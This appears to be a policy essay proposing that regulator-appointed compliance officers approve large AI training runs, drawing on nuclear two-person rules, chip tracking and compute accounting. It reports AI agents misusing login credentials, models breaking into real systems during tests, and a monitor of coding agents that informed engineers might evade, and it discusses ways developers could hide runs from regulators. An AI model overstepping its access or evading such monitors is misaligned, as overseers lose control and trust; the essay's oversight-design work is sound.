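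Anthropic also plans to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them more access to its models and internal information. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company promises a policy proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators. The roadmap covers their funding, access and independence, but does not mention giving them the power to block a training run.

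### Approving commands out of habit

Anthropic's staff already approve a great many computer commands when they use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The agent usually has to ask before running a command that isn't on the user's approved list. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. It suspects that users grow careless because almost every command they see is harmless. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

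The guards at Y-12 who mistook hammering for construction work had learned the same lesson from false alarms. A compliance officer would have less reason to hurry than an engineer who wants a program finished, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem.

A developer could leave small jobs to automatic checks, but these also produce many warnings. Anthropic uses a second AI model to monitor its coding agents for harmful actions, and in early 2026 this monitor raised about 10,000 warnings a week. Other models filtered and summarized the warnings, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in one test, but an engineer who knew how it worked might evade it more often than the simulated attackers did.

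### Personnel screening

Anthropic has considered something like the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, lists candidate security projects from February 2026, including a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, with set screening criteria, monitoring and a duty to report. By April, the company had chosen two other projects: a mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving which model produced a given output.

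Anthropic may well check the people it hires, since employers commonly run background checks, and it could have started a vetting program separately. But in early 2026 the company was treating continuous vetting as an idea to try out, whereas the PRP has required it for decades.

Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring what people do on its computers. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. Such records could expose two colluding employees who had both passed every background check, provided that someone independent examined them. In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of the test transcripts. It searched for such incidents only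 because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run would have even less reason to search its records.

### How many people a run needs

Anthropic's account of training Mythos Preview mentions the owners of practice tasks, human reviewers, a monitoring team and two research teams, but gives no headcount. Developers' technical reports often credit hundreds of people, but these lists are a poor guide to how many a run needs, because they include people who tested the finished model or built a tool years earlier. They also don't show how few people could manage a run in secret.

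AI is clearly taking over much of the work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These are different companies, and the share of code AI writes doesn't measure the share of jobs it has taken over, because an engineer who used to write code may now spend the day checking it.

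Research is harder to automate than coding, but models are getting better at it too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that a model Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos 5 had scored 50.3 percent. Benzinga reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. According to the roadmap, it is plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

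In the spring of 2026, a human still had to decide on each warning, which created a backlog of practice tasks. But a backlog like that gives a company a strong reason to automate those decisions too.

### Why fewer people make an approver matter more

Anyone who knowingly works on a covert training run might report it. If each of *n* such people has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose a compliance officer must also approve the run, understands what it is and has a 50 percent chance of reporting it.

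| Staff who know about the run | Chance of a report without the officer | With the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 93% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 10% | 55% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |

The officer adds 6 or 7 percentage points when 100 employees know and 45 points when only five do. In the last row, a chief executive runs everything through AI agents, and the officer is the only other person who knows. These percentages are illustrative, and the first row is probably too optimistic about large teams. The 92 missile officers decertified in the Malmstrom cheating scandal show that a large group can stay silent. If employees tend to stay silent together, an outside officer is valuable even while the team is still large.

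AI agents might refuse to help with a covert run, or report it. A developer shouldn't get much credit for that possibility, because the developer trains the agents, writes their instructions and can replace one that objects. Stix and colleagues worry that companies will keep their most capable systems for internal use, where outsiders know little about them. They propose an oversight board and a monitoring team within each company, and want companies to share critical information with government agencies. Sharing information is the most important of these measures for detecting covert runs, because a board that answers only to the company could keep a run secret.

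Automation also makes the officer's work harder. On a project with 100 people, an officer who doubts the official description of a computing job can ask a junior engineer what it is for. There are few people to ask if the project is run by three people and a thousand AI agents, and the agents can produce convincing documents for a project that doesn't exist. The officer would then have even more reason to see the code and records firsthand, and would probably need AI tools that the developer doesn't control.

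The approval also has to be something an agent can't give. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways its user had not intended. If an officer approves runs with a password stored on the company's network, an agent might find and use it, with or without an engineer's encouragement. A physical key that the officer has to touch for each approval, like the ones Anthropic's employees use to request model weights, would be much harder for software to misuse.

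## Requiring a compliance officer's approval for large training runs

No published proposal appears to require a compliance officer based at the developer to approve every large training run, but several come close. They differ mainly in who gives the approval and in whether anything stops a run that lacks it.

### The nearest proposals

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest dividing the "start switch" for the riskiest runs among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. AI chips would start a job only after every party had signed it with a cryptographic key. Sastry and colleagues compare the idea to the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares it to a "two-person rule", but rates it speculative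 and reports that nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear who would choose the signers, how they would manage the keys, and what would happen if one of them did not respond.

A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer in practice. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved them in writing. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. Both inspectors are outsiders, so each government has some protection if the other is lenient with its own developers.

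More proposals call for licensing than for a compliance officer's approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four include an authority's approval before training. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants developers to get a license for any run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States register and license runs above the same threshold. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that developers would first have to notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. But a licensing requirement does not by itself prevent an engineer from starting an unlicensed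 run.

The main laws and orders that Ansari reviews are weaker. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose a systemic risk, and requires their developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large runs until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers to supply their own computation figures. As Ansari describes them, neither required someone else to approve a run before it could go ahead, though a narrower or newer law might.

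Other researchers would detect violations rather than block them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to do this, including inspecting data centers, interviewing developers' staff and rewarding whistleblowers. An approval rule would need many of these checks too, because a compliance officer can refuse only the runs that developers submit for approval.

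### Where to set the threshold

If a country adopts the rule and has a regulator enforce it, the threshold has to be high enough that officers can examine each request properly. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take on clusters of H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip, if each chip worked at 40 percent of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
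|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |

A developer with a million such chips could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year, or about 125 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, if it did nothing else. Belfield wrote in 2024 that companies carried out frontier runs only once or twice a year, but a fixed threshold covers more of a developer's ordinary work as its clusters grow.

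A reasonable starting point would be to require the officer's approval for runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers would also register every run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the officer would examine a random sample of them. The regulator would have to revise both thresholds regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP partly to leave room for such progress. If they are right about where the danger begins, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is much too high a threshold, and the regulator would need many more officers or a ban.

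### The officer's position and powers

The regulator should employ the officers, pay them from a levy on all developers and assign them at random. A developer could object to an officer who had a conflict of interest, but could not pick the replacement. Only the regulator could dismiss an officer. Officers could not own shares in a developer, and would have to wait several years after leaving the regulator before working for one. They would also move to a different developer every two years or so, although this would send someone who knows one company's secrets to a competitor.

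For each request, the officer would see the code, the data, the settings, the number of chips and the expected amount of computation. Scher and colleagues propose that developers submit much the same material. Under their proposal, access to the data would be supervised and logged to protect secrets, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. Nobody can read an entire training dataset, so the officer would also need technical staff, analysis tools that the developer does not control, and the right to question any engineer.

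The officer should decide only whether the job matches its description and whether the rules allow a job of that description. The regulator's specialists could separately consider whether the finished model would be safe, which is a much harder question. The officer would send the regulator a provisional decision before discussing the request with the engineers, because half a minute of conversation was enough to align the choices of paired officials in Horten's experiment.

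The cluster's job scheduler would enforce the decision by requiring two digital signatures for any job above the threshold, one from the officer's physical key and one from the regulator's computer. The computer would sign automatically once it had recorded the request and the officer's approval. Even a corrupt officer could not then approve a run without the regulator learning that it existed, although the developer could still use an accomplice to lie about the run's details.

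The officer could renew each seven-day permit if the job had not changed, and could approve a set of small changes in advance, as in the draft treaty. Petrie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* why an expiring license is safer than a remote stop command. The owner of a device controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop, but blocking messages would not renew an expired license.

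Their devices would enforce licenses on the chip, which would be harder to get around than a scheduler. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. A rule adopted sooner would have to rely on the scheduler, with the regulator checking any change to it.

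A log would record every request, refusal, permit, restart and change to the scheduler. The regulator would hold a copy that the developer could not alter, so if managers took a refused request to a more willing officer, the first officer's refusal would stay on record.

Officers would have to tell the regulator within a day about any refusal, any invitation to break the rules and any pressure to approve a run. Failing to do so would be an offense. The regulator would not punish an officer who promptly reported an honest mistake.

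The regulator could also pay engineers to report violations. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received a total of $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A fixed payment would be better for officers, because a payment that grew with the penalty might tempt them to wait until a small violation became a large one.

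When an officer was ill or on vacation, the regulator would send a substitute from its pool. If nobody was available, the run would wait. Existing permits would remain valid until they expired, and anyone could stop a run without permission.

Legislators might prefer to let a run start if the officer missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar provision in a proposed framework for testing models before release. Under the framework, a US government center would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if the center did not finish in time. The requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up. If training runs were also approved by default, a government that wanted to weaken the rule could do so by hiring too few officers.

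### Who would have to help

A rogue team inside a company is the violator most like the lone airman of the nuclear rule, because the company's leaders want the rule kept. The team would need the compliance officer's help, but the officer would be hard to recruit because the team has no power over someone who works for the regulator, and it would also risk exposure to its own managers. Ordinary budget controls might stop the team even without the officer, since it would have to explain to those managers why 100,000 chips were busy for a month. Its best chance would be to deceive the officer by presenting the run as part of an approved project.

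A chief executive can order a training run and approve its budget, and most of the engineers would have no reason to ask whether the company had told the regulator. The chief executive might therefore need few knowing accomplices, or none, to carry out an unreported run. If a compliance officer has to approve each large run, the chief executive must win over an officer whom the company did not choose and cannot fire.

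The officer may still be tempted by money, or persuaded that a rival is about to get ahead. But a single report would expose the whole plan, so the rule probably adds more protection here than against a rogue team. A chief executive also decides what hardware the company buys and where to install it, and might avoid the officer by using chips the regulator does not know about, though that would require help from suppliers and data center staff instead.

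If the officer is the company's own employee, the rule still guards against a rogue team, but it is only a formal check on the chief executive, who can appoint someone willing to approve the run or replace someone who refuses. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal for reviewing a company's government contracts, has the same weakness. Its seven-person review body would report to the company's chief scientist, who would also appoint its members, six of them from the company's own divisions.

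However, one of its provisions would prevent a chief executive from quietly weakening the body just before a covert run. The company would have to give employees 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate or structure, and disclose any outstanding findings of non-compliance. For a training run, automatic notice to the regulator would be even more valuable, because it would not depend on the employee's courage.

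A government that directs the violation hardly needs to look for an accomplice, because it can order its regulator to approve the run, replace any officer who refuses, and classify the project so that reporting it is a crime. The second person therefore has to answer to a different government, as an American custodian does at an allied nuclear base. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, China would need an American inspector's help to get a forbidden run approved at a monitored site, and the United States would need a Chinese inspector's. Recruiting either inspector would be about as hard as recruiting a spy. If both governments wanted to break the limits, though, they would not need any other country's approval for the run.

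A state would more likely train the model at a site inspectors don't visit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a violator might involve only a small, well-vetted group kept under surveillance. A state with nuclear weapons already has experience with such screening and could use it to choose people who would keep an illegal project secret.

### Runs that the officer never sees or misunderstands

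The rule has no effect on unregistered hardware, so the regulator has to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

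Searching for data center buildings is reliable only for large sites. Satellite images usually reveal data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is visible. One image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive features visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could actively hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

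According to the earlier table, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need ten months to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only 29 days for one of 10<sup>25</sup>. A lower threshold would therefore be harder to enforce and would give the officers more work. With 100,000 chips, even the larger run would take only about a month.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more confident in tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies, including NVIDIA and its main manufacturer, TSMC. The draft treaty would require governments to update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Tracking helps less with chips that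 disappeared before it began, so the regulator would still need inspections, informants and foreign intelligence.

Developers can also split a run into parts that each fall below the threshold, or misreport it. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The regulator therefore has to add up related work across companies and sites, which no single officer can do. Counting computation also misses some improvements, such as those a model gains by learning from a larger model's outputs.

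The main check on declared data centers is compute accounting. A developer lists what its chips did, inspectors verify the list, and both check whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the log accounts for all but 3 million of them, the gap is enough for about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. A developer would need almost two years of such gaps to hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With the same percentage unexplained, a cluster ten times as large could hide that run in ten weeks, so the regulator can tolerate only a smaller percentage of unexplained time at larger sites.

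Some of the measurements may not be precise enough for that. Baker and colleagues judge that sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, suit agreements under which a small undeclared share does little harm. Scher and Thiergart suggest instead limiting the connections of chips that a developer says it uses only to answer customers' questions. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but links to the outside too slow for efficient training with other groups.

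An officer who believes a false description will approve the run, so someone has to compare the description with the work. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training. Inspectors then repeat part of the run from one saved copy, on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Ansari rates this method as still needing research, because nobody has yet shown how to make it both efficient and secure against a developer who tries to cheat.

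Software can also recognize AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but the tests did not include systematic attempts to disguise the training. Simpler checks would catch more obvious lies. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it used a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations.

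### How AI training differs from nuclear custody

Nuclear custodians guard a known number of weapons. Even when the Air Force lost track of six warheads at Minot, it knew how many it was supposed to have. A regulator can count chips, but it can't count copies of a model. Sastry and colleagues point out that published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training, whereas knowing how to design a nuclear weapon often isn't enough to build one. Approval before training therefore has to come with protection against theft of the weights.

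A compliance officer is in a better position than a launch officer because a training run takes much longer than a launch. Turning a launch key takes seconds, and nobody can reverse the launch. A training run of several weeks gives an officer who was deceived time to notice something odd, and one who is frightened time to ask for help. The regulator can also stop the run by refusing the next permit.

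AI developers also have less need for speed. The armed forces weakened several nuclear safeguards so that they could launch within minutes, but no training run has to start that quickly. A regulator can insist that a run wait for an absent officer, but such a delay would be hard to accept for a weapon meant to deter an attack. Developers who fear their competitors will still ask for exceptions, and a government may grant them if it fears another country.

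Training runs are more frequent than launches, but the two-person rule also covers everyday maintenance and transport, which makes the two settings more alike. During such routine work, the crews at Minot stopped checking what they were moving. Compliance officers would face the same risk of getting bored and no longer checking.

Compliance officers would also find it harder to recognize a violation. A missile technician follows a written procedure, so a trained colleague can see when a step is wrong. AI researchers are paid to try things nobody has done before, so an unusual job may be a violation or a good idea. This is the main reason for the officer to check a job's description against measurements instead of relying on a sense of what looks normal.

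International arms control is in some ways a closer model than the two-person rule. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with certain preparations, the main difficulties of verifying rules on AI hardware would be no worse than those that countries have managed in nuclear agreements. AI chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. But Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

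### Costs and objections

The officers would cost little. If a developer with a million chips carried out the maximum of 125 runs a year above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and one officer needed a week to examine each run, three officers could do the work. At a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the developer would need about 28 officers. The inspections, chip registers and secure equipment that support their work would cost more.

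Delay could cost more. If 100,000 chips sat idle for three days before a 29-day run, the developer would waste computing time equal to about a tenth of the run's. It could avoid most of that by applying early and using the chips for other work in the meantime. Belfield argues that companies already plan and check frontier runs at length. But changes during a run are harder to predict. A developer that alters its training tasks every few days would need quick decisions from an officer who already knows the project.

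Officers who decide quickly can start approving requests routinely, so the regulator would still need to test them by planting bad requests. It should also watch for officers who refuse too often, since officers will get more blame for approving one dangerous run than for blocking ten useful ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto can concentrate power in whoever holds it and obstruct good projects as well as bad ones. Developers should therefore have a right to one quick appeal to a separate panel.

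Officers with access to code and data could also leak secrets or become targets for spies. Sastry and colleagues hope that cryptographic proofs might eventually let a developer demonstrate facts about a run without revealing its details. Until then, an officer who sees too little is easy to deceive, so developers have to share some secrets for the rule to work.

Another objection is that a large run already needs the cooperation of so many people that one more hardly matters. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the reports on three well-known models:

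| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

These lists are inconsistent with one another and leave out people such as data center builders. The objection still partly holds if hundreds of people know that a run is illegal, because the officer then adds little to the chance that someone reports it.

But the people who work on a run don't have to know that it is covert. An engineer who repairs failed chips, or a specialist who cleans the data, does the same job whether or not the company has told the regulator about the run. Only people who know what the company has declared can recognize the violation, and there may be five of them on a project that employs 300. Automation will reduce the number of other staff, but this group could be small already.

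Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the authorities. Under an approval rule, the regulator could show all of a developer's employees a list of the developer's approved runs, with the project name, dates and approximate size of each. An engineer working on a large run that was not on the list would have good reason to call the regulator. The list would cost very little and would be worth having even in a country that decided against compliance officers.
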